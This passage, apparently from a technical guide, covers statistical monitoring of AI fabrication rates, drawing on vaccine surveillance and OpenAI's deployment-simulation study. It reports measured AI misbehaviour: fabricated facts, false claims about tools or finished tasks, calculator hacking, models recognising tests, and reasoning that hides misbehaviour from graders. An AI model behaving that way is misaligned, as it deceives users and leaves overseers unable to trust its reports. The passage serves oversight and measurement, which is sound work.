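| CUSUM score of 6 or more | 390 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 9.2 weeks |

The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than a weekly limit of 14 and still detects both changes sooner. A weekly limit of 12 is fastest, but only because it triggers alarms so easily.

*Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) found the same advantage when it calculated how quickly hospitals could detect a rise in bad outcomes. Each chart was set to give about the same number of false alarms. When the rate rose from 1% to 3%, a chart of the rate in successive batches of patients needed 600 patients on average to detect the rise. A moving average that gave more weight to recent patients needed 350, and the CUSUM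 needed 320. The CUSUM's score is hard to interpret, so an operator should plot the weekly rate beside it.

A grader's labels can sometimes speed up the alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with labels from a second model. In its test, researchers made a small question-answering model deteriorate by giving it prompts it could not answer correctly. The combined method shortened the average time to an alarm and kept false alarms below the target of 15%. The deterioration in this test was much larger than a rise from 0.3% to 0.6%, where the grader's false flags would add far more noise.

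### Charts of the gaps between fabrications

An operator can also count the answers between one fabrication and the next and plot the counts on a *g-chart*. In the invented service, the average gap is 333 answers. The chart is good at showing that a repair has worked, because a long gap is strong evidence of a lower rate. Only about one gap in 100 exceeds 1,533 answers at the usual rate, compared with one in ten if a repair halves the rate. An operator that treated a gap that long as a sign of improvement would get a false signal about once every four months if nothing had changed, but would detect a halving in about three weeks on average.

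Short gaps are much less informative. At the usual rate, the next fabrication has a 3% chance of coming within ten answers, and doubling the rate raises that only to 6%. At the settings Neuburger and colleagues compared, the g-chart could not detect increases. It could detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, but needed 2,400 patients on average, compared with 1,500 for a CUSUM designed to detect decreases.

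### The sequential test used for vaccines

Vaccine researchers also need to check their data repeatedly without raising too many false alarms. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink links the vaccination and medical records of more than nine million people, and its researchers test for harms every week. They first used the *sequential probability ratio test* to judge whether the data fitted "no increase" or one particular increase better. Davis (2013) recalls in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that the test gave opposite results for the same vaccine, depending on whether the researchers tested for a 20% increase or a doubling.

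The same could happen in the hypothetical service. If the rate rose by 20%, experts would find about 7.2 fabrications a week. That is closer to the usual 6 than to the 12 expected after a doubling, so a test for a doubling would favour no change. A test for a 20% rise would correctly favour the rise.

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician with the network, solved this problem with the *maximised sequential probability ratio test* (MaxSPRT), which uses whatever increase fits the data best. If experts have found c fabrications since monitoring began and expected μ (mu), the test statistic is

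LLR = c × ln(c / μ) − (c − μ)

when c is greater than μ, and zero otherwise. The operator sets the limit in advance from the length of the monitoring and the chance of a false alarm it will accept over that whole period. For a year of weekly tests at the invented service, a limit of 4 keeps that chance below 5%. The alarm then sounds if experts find 15 fabrications in the first week, 84 in the first ten weeks (when they expected 60) or 351 in the first fifty (when they expected 300). As data accumulate, the test can detect smaller increases.

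However, MaxSPRT is slow to detect a change that starts late. If the rate doubled after 40 normal weeks, the earlier data would dilute the rise, and MaxSPRT would need about nine more weeks to reach the limit, while the CUSUM would need fewer than three. MaxSPRT suits vaccines because a vaccine that causes harm usually does so from its first doses. An operator could start a new MaxSPRT with every model update and use a CUSUM to catch changes that nobody announced.

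### A vaccine signal and its follow-up

In 2005 the US approved MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. From 2007 the Datalink's researchers checked every week for six possible harms in children aged 12 to 23 months, including seizures. They compared the number of seizures with the number they expected from earlier vaccinations, and set the limit for raising an alarm so that the chance of a false one over several years stayed below 5%.

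The test signalled a problem after about 43,000 doses, according to *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*. Seizures caused by fever were about twice as common 7 to 10 days after the combined MMRV vaccine as after separate injections of the measles-mumps-rubella and chickenpox vaccines. The risk was still small, with final rates of 8.5 per 10,000 children after MMRV and 4.2 after separate injections, according to the CDC's *MMRV Vaccine Safety Studies*. At those rates, 43,000 doses would produce about 37 seizures instead of 18.

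The researchers then looked for other explanations:

- *Wrong diagnoses.* Analysts who did not know which vaccine a child had received read 451 medical charts. They confirmed 94% of the cases as seizures and 87% as fever seizures, with similar results for both groups.
- *A bad batch.* At the largest site, the increased risk was not limited to particular batches.
- *Differences between the children.* When the researchers compared the days of highest risk with a later period in the same children, they still found roughly double the risk with MMRV.

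By October 2008 the data covered 83,107 children given MMRV and 376,354 given separate injections. The relative risk of a seizure with MMRV was 1.98 (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73), and there was one additional seizure for every 2,300 doses of MMRV.

The researchers reported the early signal to the government's vaccine advisory committee in February 2008, and the committee withdrew its preference for MMRV before the follow-up was finished. After the follow-up, the CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose unless the parents preferred the combined vaccine.

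Other signals fade. In January 2023 the CDC announced that the same system had detected possible strokes among people aged 65 and over after Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster. *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* reports that no other monitoring system found the problem and that the signal weakened over the next eight weeks. Weekly tests can do little to correct for differences between groups, so *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends following them with a large, well-designed study.

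### Many alarms at once

One alarm on all traffic could miss a problem in a single topic. Suppose the operator of the invented service separately monitors 200 combinations of topic and model version, with 2,000 answers checked in each. If the usual rate is 0.3% in all of them, the limit of 12 would give about four false alarms a week, and the CUSUM about one every two weeks.

A stricter weekly limit reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the original 2% risk among the 200 combinations, leaving 0.01% for each. It then takes 18 fabrications in a week to trigger the alarm, which would catch a doubled rate in only 6% of weeks and a tripled rate in 53%.

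If the operator can tolerate some false alarms, it can control their share of all alarms. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the usual method in 1995. The operator calculates how likely each combination's count, or a higher one, would be at the usual rate, and ranks the combinations from least to most likely. To keep false alarms to at most one in five on average, it compares the first probability with a limit of 20% / 200 = 0.1%, the second with 0.2%, the third with 0.3% and so on. It then finds the last combination within its limit and investigates it and all those ranked above it.

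| Rank | Fabrications found | Chance of that many or more | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.006% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 15 | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 14 | 0.36% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 12 | 2.0% | 0.5% |

If no later combination is within its limit, the operator investigates the first four. The Bonferroni limit would have found only the first.

Combinations with different amounts of traffic need different limits. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* simulates each hospital's CUSUM to find the limit that gives a chosen chance of a false alarm. Larger hospitals get looser limits, which can produce odd results. One large hospital passed although a third of its recorded cases were adverse events, while another, with 29%, set off an alarm. An operator using this method should check that its busiest topics do not pass despite high fabrication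 rates.

Having experts check the 400,000 answers would take about 31,000 hours a week, which is unrealistic, so the operator would have to chart the grader's flags for most combinations. If all 200 combinations had equal traffic, each would receive about 11,500 answers a week. The grader described earlier, with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would flag about 142 of them, or about 170 if the fabrication rate doubled. The operator could detect this increase about as often as with the expert audit, without using any expert time. But, as with the monthly totals earlier, a slight fall in the grader's specificity would raise the number of flags almost as much.

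### What else moves the measured rate

Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that operators should look for changes in the whole system, because users, retrieved documents and tools can change as well as the model.

The measured rate may change because a vendor updates the model behind the grader or because reviewers become stricter. If experts began wrongly flagging one more sound answer in every 1,000, the expected weekly count would rise from 6 to 8, and the limit of 12 would give a false alarm about once in nine weeks. Vaccine researchers had a similar problem when they tested their system on old data. A newer whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it had replaced, although earlier trials had suggested the opposite. Davis attributes the apparent increase mainly to health plans getting better at recording seizures.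 When the researchers corrected for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model with every conversation. A new instruction to "always give a source", for example, might make the model invent more sources. Other product changes can have similar effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about worse answers in early 2026 to three changes in its products, and found that the API, through which other companies use its models, was unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different group of users on its own schedule. The complaints were about quality in general, not fabrication, but they show why a total can hide a problem. If a change tripled the fabrication rate for 5%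 of the invented service's traffic, the expected weekly count would rise only from 6 to 6.6.

Faults in retrieval or infrastructure can change the fabrication rate. Many services search a collection of documents before the model answers, and if the search fails, the model may answer from memory without telling the user. Faults can also affect which computers handle a request. In August and September 2025, three separate infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse. According to InfoQ (2025), they produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. An operator should record the server, software version and search result for every answer, so that it can compare fabrication rates across servers,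 versions and search results.

*New users.* Suppose legal questions make up 4% of the invented service's traffic, and 3% of the answers to them contain fabrications, compared with 0.19% of other answers. The overall rate is then 0.30%. If a group of law firms joins and legal questions rise to 10% of traffic, the overall rate rises to 0.47% although the model is unchanged. The operator can correct for this by calculating the rate for each topic and weighting the rates by the old shares of traffic, which gives 0.30% again. It should report both figures, because users are receiving more fabrications.

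A news event such as an election or an earthquake can raise the fabrication rate, because many users may ask about events that happened after the model's training data ended. The extra fabrications are real, but the rate may fall again when people lose interest, even if nobody repairs the model.

### Telling the causes apart

The operator can identify most of these causes with three routine checks.

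The operator can have the grader recheck a fixed set of old answers every week. Because the answers never change, a lasting change in the verdicts must come from the grader. The set has to be large to reveal small changes. Five weeks of audits would supply nearly 10,000 sound answers. With 10,000, a fall in specificity from 99% to 98.8% would raise false flags from about 100 to 120. For human reviewers, the operator can mix a smaller number of old answers into each week's batch without identifying them.

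The operator can also run a fixed set of prompts through the live system every week. If the new answers contain more fabrications and the grader has not changed, something in the service has changed. Random prompts would produce too few fabrications, so the operator should choose difficult ones. If 20% of the answers to 1,000 difficult prompts normally contain fabrications, a rise to 25% would add about 50 cases, which is hard to explain by chance. The set doesn't measure the overall rate, and it needs occasional additions to cover new topics. The operator should run the old and expanded sets together for a few weeks so that it doesn't mistake the effect of the additions for a change in the model.

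When an operator introduces a new model version, it can keep the old one running and randomly assign users to one or the other. Both versions then receive the same mix of questions during the same news events. The operator should keep each user on one version rather than assign each answer separately, because an invented fact in one answer can affect the next.

| Cause | Old answers rechecked | Fixed prompts rerun | Old and new versions in parallel |
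|---|---|---|---|
| Grader has changed | Verdicts change | Measured rate changes | Both measured rates change |
| New model version is worse | No change | Rate rises on the new version | Only the new version's rate is higher |
| Shared search index has failed | No change | Rate rises | Both rates rise |
| New users or a news event | No change | Little or no change | Both rates rise |

The table assumes one cause at a time. If a grader update and a model update happen in the same week, the operator may not be able to separate their effects, so it should schedule them apart. It may also need to recalibrate automatic checks after a model change. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes a retrieval system in which researchers replaced a small model with a smaller one. With settings based on the old model's scores, the system's miss rate rose to 16.4%, above its 10% target, but it was 9.9%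 with settings based on fresh data from the new model.

### From an alarm to a response

The operator should decide before an alarm what evidence each response requires. Steps that use few resources and are easy to reverse need less evidence. Without these decisions, the operator may argue about the standard of proof while users continue to receive fabrications. If the hypothetical service's fabrication rate has doubled, users receive about 1,000 extra fabrications a day.

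| Response | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Review the cases | One count or score over its limit, or a run of similar reports |
| Draw a fresh sample | A second expert confirms the fabrications, and the old answers show no change in the grader |
| Restrict the affected feature | The fresh sample also has a high rate, or experts confirm a single case that could cause serious harm |
| Warn users | Experts have confirmed the problem and know which answers it may affect, and users may have relied on them |
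| Roll back the model | A parallel comparison shows that the new version is worse, and the old version has no more serious fault |

Reviewing the cases can end many investigations within a day. For example, if 9 of 13 fabrications came from one customer's faulty template, the operator can repair it. If the cases have nothing in common, chance or a general change is more likely.

The fresh sample must exclude the answers that set off the alarm. The operator investigated the topic because its count was high, so including those answers would exaggerate the rate. Suppose experts check 8,000 new answers from the suspect topic, which would contain 24 fabrications on average at the usual rate. Confirming the alarm only if they find 36 or more would dismiss about 99% of false alarms and detect a doubled rate about 97% of the time. The operator can reduce the amount of checking by using the grader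 to sort the answers first.

Operators can restrict a feature simply by stopping the model from citing court cases until a register lookup has found them. Xie also suggests switching to a fallback system or sending answers for human review. One confirmed instance of an invented drug dose is enough to justify such action.

Warnings work best when they are specific. An operator with logs can find everyone who received a legal answer from the affected version and ask them to check the citations, even if it doesn't know which answers contain fabrications. An operator can also publish a notice before it knows the cause, as Anthropic did during the 2025 faults when it said it was investigating. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) then reported on September 12 that the company had found the causes and put fixes in place, and on September 17 that the incident was over.

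Rolling back needs the strongest evidence because the old version has faults too. If the new version invents more court cases but fewer drug doses, the operator might do better sending only legal questions to the old one. The operator may also need to roll back a system prompt or a search index instead of the model. Afterwards, it should check that the rate has fallen. Showing that a doubled rate has returned to normal takes as many answers as detecting the doubling did, or nearly four weeks of audits at 2,000 answers a week for each period compared. If the problem was confined to one topic, sampling only that topic gives the result sooner.

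## Replaying real conversations to confirm a signal or test a new model

In a *replay*, the operator runs a past conversation through a model again, hundreds of times if necessary, and judges the new answers. It is the counterpart of the drug-safety test in which a patient stops taking a drug and later takes it again. The operator can also replay conversations through a model it hasn't released yet to forecast how often that model will fabricate.

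### Rerunning a reported conversation

A replay should start at the turn where the fabrication first appeared. If the model invented a court case in its second answer and the user reported the fifth, replaying only the fifth would start from a conversation that already contains the invented case. The operator restores everything else the model received, including the system prompt and any documents returned by search, and uses the same settings. Reviewers then apply the usual case definition to each new answer.

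One rerun proves little, because a conversation that leads to a fabrication 30% of the time has a 70% chance of producing an answer without one. If the rate is 1%, even 100 reruns have a 37% chance of producing no fabrications, and the operator would need about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%.

A user's report may be correct even if the operator can't reproduce the fabrication. Suppose every answer from the invented service carried the same 0.3% risk. Rerunning a conversation that had produced a real fabrication would then produce another in only 3 of 1,000 attempts. At the other extreme, if 30,000 conversations always led to a fabrication and the rest never did, the operator could reproduce every confirmed report. Real traffic is probably somewhere in between. The conversations worth tracing to a cause are those that often produce fabrications when rerun.

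Tests built from users' reports are biased against the model that users reported, as noted earlier, so the operator should compare new answers only with other new answers. Suppose users have reported 200 fabrications by version B of a model. The operator replays each of those conversations once on version B and once on the older version A. Version B fabricates in 80 of them and version A in 76, a small difference. Comparing version A's 76 with the original 200 would make version A look much better than version B, because many of the original fabrications happened by chance.

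### Changing one element at a time

Suppose a pharmacist reports that the hypothetical service gave a dose that appears in no reference book. That month the operator had switched to a new model version, rebuilt the search index of medicine leaflets, and added "always give a specific figure" to the system prompt. The operator replays the conversation 200 times with the setup that produced the reported answer, then 200 times for each change with only that change reversed.

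| Setup | Answers with an invented dose, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Everything as reported | 60 |
| Old model version | 54 |
| Old search index | 4 |
| Old system prompt | 22 |

The difference between 60 and 54 could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence against the new model version. The search index is the main cause. The operator inspects the rebuilt index and finds that it no longer contains the leaflet for this medicine.

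The system prompt also matters, but perhaps only when the search finds nothing and the model should admit that it doesn't know the dose. To check, the operator restores both the old index and the old prompt and gets 3 invented doses, about the same as with the old index alone. The new instruction therefore does little harm while the search works, but the operator should still rewrite it because searches will sometimes fail.

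These 1,000 runs concern one question about one medicine. To find out whether the index has caused a wider problem, the operator could replay several hundred different questions about medicines, once with the old index and once with the new one. It should draw them at random from the logs, not from users' reports. Replaying works only if the operator saved the old index and prompt and the vendor still offers the old model.

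### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Replaying a random sample of conversations through an unreleased model gives a forecast of its behaviour in real use. Williams and colleagues, whose measurements of ChatGPT traffic appear in earlier sections, tested this idea under the name "deployment simulation". It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from the current model's traffic, keep each conversation up to that message, and delete the rest.
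2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Count each known kind with a grader whose instructions are then frozen. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, the newest. The graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven involved disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine included fabricated facts, false claims about tools, and signs in the model's reasoning that it had classified the conversation as a test.

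The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the measured rates until the next day. The team produced the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 entirely in retrospect.

Replay also reduces the risk that a model will behave differently because it recognises a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the material from every group of conventional tests.

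### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 turns, an error of that size means a forecast of about 15 or about 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a calculation as a web search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 turns and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

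Across 60 pairs of forecast and measured rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that separates common behaviours from rare ones will score well. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates measured for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

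The simulation did best at predicting the direction of change. Among behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, it was right in 12 of 13 cases. The one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which became more common when the simulation had predicted a fall. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, was right in 7 of the 13. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where no model misbehaved on the test, so it could not predict any change.

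All 13 cases concern disallowed content, so they do not show that replay can predict whether fabrication will rise or fall. Nine of them come from the retrospective forecasts. When Williams and colleagues included the other kinds of behaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

### The miss on fabricated facts

The simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would present fabricated facts in 127 of every 100,000 turns, about half GPT-5.2's rate of 268. The measured rate was 322, about two and a half times the forecast and a fifth higher than GPT-5.2's rate. Assuming that the rate would stay at 268 would have given an estimate only 17% too low.

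Chance is a poor explanation. If the simulation used all of the study's roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast was based on about 250 fabrications, and sampling error would normally change it by no more than about 12%.

The study's other categories of false statement give a mixed picture. All rates are per 100,000 turns, and the totals use unrounded figures.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
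|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| False claims about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| False claims to have finished a task | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 2 | 35 |
| False claims to be working in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 616 | 620 | 832 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of false claims about tools would triple. But it would not have helped an operator whose case definition covers all five categories, because the forecast total was almost the same as the old total, and both were about a quarter too low.

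Fabricated facts also had a large effect on the study's main hypothesis, which was that the simulation would forecast better than the previous model's rates. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the measured result:

score = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate, q is the measured rate, and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its total score was 0.00065 higher than that of the old rates, so its average was slightly worse. The statistical test did not support the hypothesis (p-value 0.66). Fabricated facts alone added 0.00100 to the difference, so the simulation would have done slightly better than the old rates without that category. Without false claims about tools, its best category, it would have done much worse. Because the result depends so heavily on one or two categories, the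 test cannot settle which method is better in general.

A copying mistake originally hid the problem. The registered analysis gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. With 74 as the old rate, the forecast of 127 seemed to correctly predict a rise and was closer than the old rate to the measured 322. The researchers found and reported the mistake, even though correcting it reduced their simulation's wins from 12 categories to 11 and raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. The hypothesis lacked clear support even with the wrong number.

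The researchers corrected a second mistake, in the comparison with the difficult prompts, after they had seen the results. With the correction, the simulation forecast better than the difficult prompts in 6 of the 9 comparable categories, down from 8, and the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047. Because they made the correction late, the researchers do not treat this result as confirmation that the simulation is better.

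### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by changing one element at a time, as the operator did with the invented dose. They first replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the results with its real traffic. The model and the users' requests were the same, so any lasting difference had to come from the simulation. They then isolated the effect of using older conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's answers in its own conversations with its answers in conversations from GPT-5.2.

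Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated answers differently from ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this.

The age of the conversations is a smaller problem, but harder to remove. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, and the GPT-5.4 measurements began on March 12. Rates can change a lot in that time. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with a new model. The researchers had drawn conversations from a long period to get a broad mix, but later concluded that the most recent ones might have been a better choice.

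An operator can reduce the effect of a flawed simulation by replaying the same conversations with both the old and the new model, then multiplying the old model's measured rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a ratio of 0.97. Multiplying GPT-5.2's measured rate of 56.0 by this ratio gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to its measured rate of 63 than the original 36.5. For the nine kinds of disallowed content with suitable figures, the adjustment reduces the median error from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.25. However, nine is a small sample, and the adjustment made some of the forecasts worse.

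For the invented service, an operator might replay 100,000 random conversations on each version. With the grader described earlier, a doubled fabrication rate would raise flags from about 1,240 to about 1,470, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But a new model may write in a style that triggers more false flags, so experts should still check samples from both versions.

### GPT-5.6 and later models

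For the GPT-5.6 system card, published in July 2026, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations on both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol, so both sets of results were simulated. They suggested that Sol would conceal uncertainty about 10% less often and misrepresent its work as complete about 30% less often. OpenAI accepted a one-in-ten risk of a false finding for each comparison and did not correct for making several comparisons, so the smaller change in particular could be due to chance.

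OpenAI did not consider the predicted increases particularly risky. It explained that "the overall rate of fabricated facts is very low" and that the grader for this category has lower precision than others. But at GPT-5.4's measured rate, the hypothetical service would give about 32,000 answers containing fabricated facts each month.

Low precision makes changes in the fabrication rate harder to see. If half of the flags are false and the number of false flags stays the same, a doubling of real fabrications would raise the total number of flags by only 50%. The grader's imprecision is a reason to have experts check the flagged answers, but it doesn't justify dismissing an increase.

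When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the simulated rates of misaligned behaviour differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.5, and chance could not explain several of the gaps. For disallowed content the factor was 1.2. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. An operator that wants to learn from its forecasts should keep a working copy of each simulation until it has measured the new model's real traffic.

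The alignment section of the September GPT-6 Astra card forecasts behaviour only for coding work inside OpenAI. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. These tasks provide little evidence of how often Astra would invent a fact for a ChatGPT user. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes a hallucination test on conversations that users had flagged, but such a test cannot measure how often hallucinations occur in ordinary traffic.

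Astra may also be harder to measure by the old method. OpenAI found that its written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain evidence of misbehaviour. The grader for fabricated facts depends on that evidence, so it could count fewer fabrications for Astra than for Sol even if users received just as many.

Astra's reasoning also mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so the last figure is not perfectly comparable, but replay may look less natural to newer models than it did to GPT-5.2. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

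### Replay without private logs

Outside researchers cannot sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. The best-known collection is WildChat. Researchers gathered it in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last answer.

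Rates estimated from WildChat differed from those in real ChatGPT traffic by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. If the true rate were 300 per 100,000, an average error would put the WildChat estimate at about 120 or 730, and the private-data forecast at about 170 or 530. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing.

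Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the graders, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI's definition of fabricated facts, however, refers to the reasoning, so an outside auditor would have to use a different definition and check claims against sources, as in an ordinary audit.

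An auditor could also replay WildChat on models from several companies to compare them on identical conversations, which no company's private logs now allow. But the errors may not stay the same, because the conversations come from people using early OpenAI models and the researchers checked the results only against ChatGPT. WildChat also contains ordinary chat, so it is a poor basis for forecasts about agents that edit files or run programs.

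### Tools, missing traffic and rare failures

Conversations that involve tools are difficult to replay. A web search may return different pages a month later, and an agent that repeats its original actions could delete a file or send an email a second time. If the model only searches documents, the operator can save the results and reuse them, unless the new model searches for something else.

For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff by asking another model to pick the real run from a pair. At first, the judging model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to live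 services. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the figure was 42% to 43%. The approach looks promising, but the simulator could introduce errors. If it invented a test result, for example, the agent might repeat it, and a grader might wrongly attribute the fabrication to the agent.

Replay also doesn't directly measure traffic outside the sample. The main study left out all use of OpenAI's models through its API, as well as the temporary chats, attached files and business accounts mentioned earlier. An operator that builds its service on the API therefore can't assume that OpenAI's rates apply to its service, but it can replay its own conversations. Even those won't include requests for a feature it hasn't launched yet.

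The researchers replaced only one answer in each conversation, so they could not see how users would have responded to the new answer. Users might challenge a new model less often if it sounds more confident, so a fabrication could persist for more turns. Replaying several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but an operator that counts fabrications per conversation may still need to try it.

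Replay has the same sample-size limits as a random audit. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In the invented service, a fabrication that occurred at that rate would reach 50 users a month. To look for rarer failures, an operator can replay more of the conversations most likely to provoke them, such as questions about drug doses for infants, and give each of those conversations less weight when estimating the overall rate.

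## What operators and outside auditors need from AI vendors

An operator can replay a reported conversation only if someone kept the full prompt and the old model still runs. The other methods also depend on records, and often no single company has them all. If the operator of the invented service rents its model from a vendor, the vendor has a record of exactly which version wrote each answer, but only the operator knows which answers its users complained about, and a regulator normally has neither record.

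### Who holds the data

| Data | Needed for | Vendor | Operator that rents the model | Regulator or outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers by version and topic | Fabrication rates | Has totals but may not know the topics | Has them for its own service | Published or requested figures |
| Exact model and serving software | Finding the cause of a change | Has both | Has only the names the vendor gives it | On request |
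| Dates of changes | Telling a model update from other causes | Has those for the model | Has those for its own prompts and search index | Major releases |
| Prompts with retrieved documents | Audits and replays | Has them if the contract allows | Has them if it keeps logs | On request |
| The model's reasoning and word probabilities | Some graders | Has both | Often has little or none | On request |
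| User reports | Finding new kinds of fabrication | Has those sent to the vendor | Has those sent to the operator | Has those sent to public bodies |
| Grader test results | Correcting the grader's count | Has them for its own graders | Has them for its own graders | Published results |
| Old versions that still run | Replays | Has them until it deletes them | Has access until the vendor withdraws it | By arrangement |

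Vendors can see less than this table might suggest. Rao and colleagues quote research on AI companies' transparency, which found that developers do not know how their models are used unless the businesses deploying them monitor that use and report it. Those businesses also miss some use because, as one workshop participant pointed out, employees use AI through personal accounts. A hospital that audits its official assistant would miss any fabrications its staff get through those accounts. Another participant asked what information should travel "up and down the value chain", and when. NIST's staff concluded that information sharing about deployed AI is still immature.

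A version name is useful only if it changes whenever the model's answers could change. Some names always point to the vendor's newest model, so an operator that uses one can get a different model overnight without changing anything. A name fixed to one model isn't enough either, because infrastructure faults can make answers worse without changing the model, as happened with Claude in 2025. The operator therefore also needs an identifier for the hardware and software that ran the model.

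Vendors should report the counts behind a grader's percentages. If a vendor reports a specificity of 99% after testing 100 sound answers, the true specificity could be from 94.6% to almost 100%. With 10,000 sound answers, the range narrows to between 98.8% and 99.2%, which is still too wide to usefully correct the invented service's count. The vendor should also supply the case definition, because a grader that accepts false reports of work will look better than one that flags them.

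If users report the same answer to both companies, the companies can recognise the duplicate only if they share an identifier for the answer.

Outside auditors have the least access, which can limit what they find. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Finding fabrications requires usage logs rather than training data, and auditors without logs are similarly limited. They can test the public service with their own prompts or replay old public conversations, such as those in WildChat, but neither method measures the fabrication rate in current traffic.

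### A minimum record

The operator of the invented service could keep the following for each answer.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, conversation and user identifiers | A4417, C902, U31 | Removing duplicates, allowing for clustering and warning users |
| Date and time | March 4, 10:15 | Detecting changes |
| Model and serving versions | Version B, server build 7 | Comparing versions |
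| System prompt, settings and search index versions | Prompt 12, index 5 | Replaying with one change at a time |
| Topic, language and whether the request calls for facts | Medicines, English, yes | Counting the right denominator |
| The user's request and earlier turns | Full text | Audits and replays |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | Saved copies | Checking claims and reports of work |
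| The answer as the user saw it | Full text | Applying the case definition |
| Grader version and verdict | Grader 3, not flagged | Choosing answers for experts to check |
| User feedback | Report, March 6 | Finding new kinds of fabrication |
| Expert verdict and version of the case definition | Fabrication, grade 3, definition 4 | Estimating the rate |
| Eligibility for audits | Yes, or the reason for exclusion | Reporting how much traffic the audit missed |

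The operator could delete most of this text after 30 days. It could choose 1% of answers at random as the model writes them and keep those 100,000 in full for a year. The sample would contain about 300 fabrications and be large enough for the audits and the replay of 100,000 conversations described earlier. The operator should run the grader before deleting anything, and also keep a random sample of the flagged answers.

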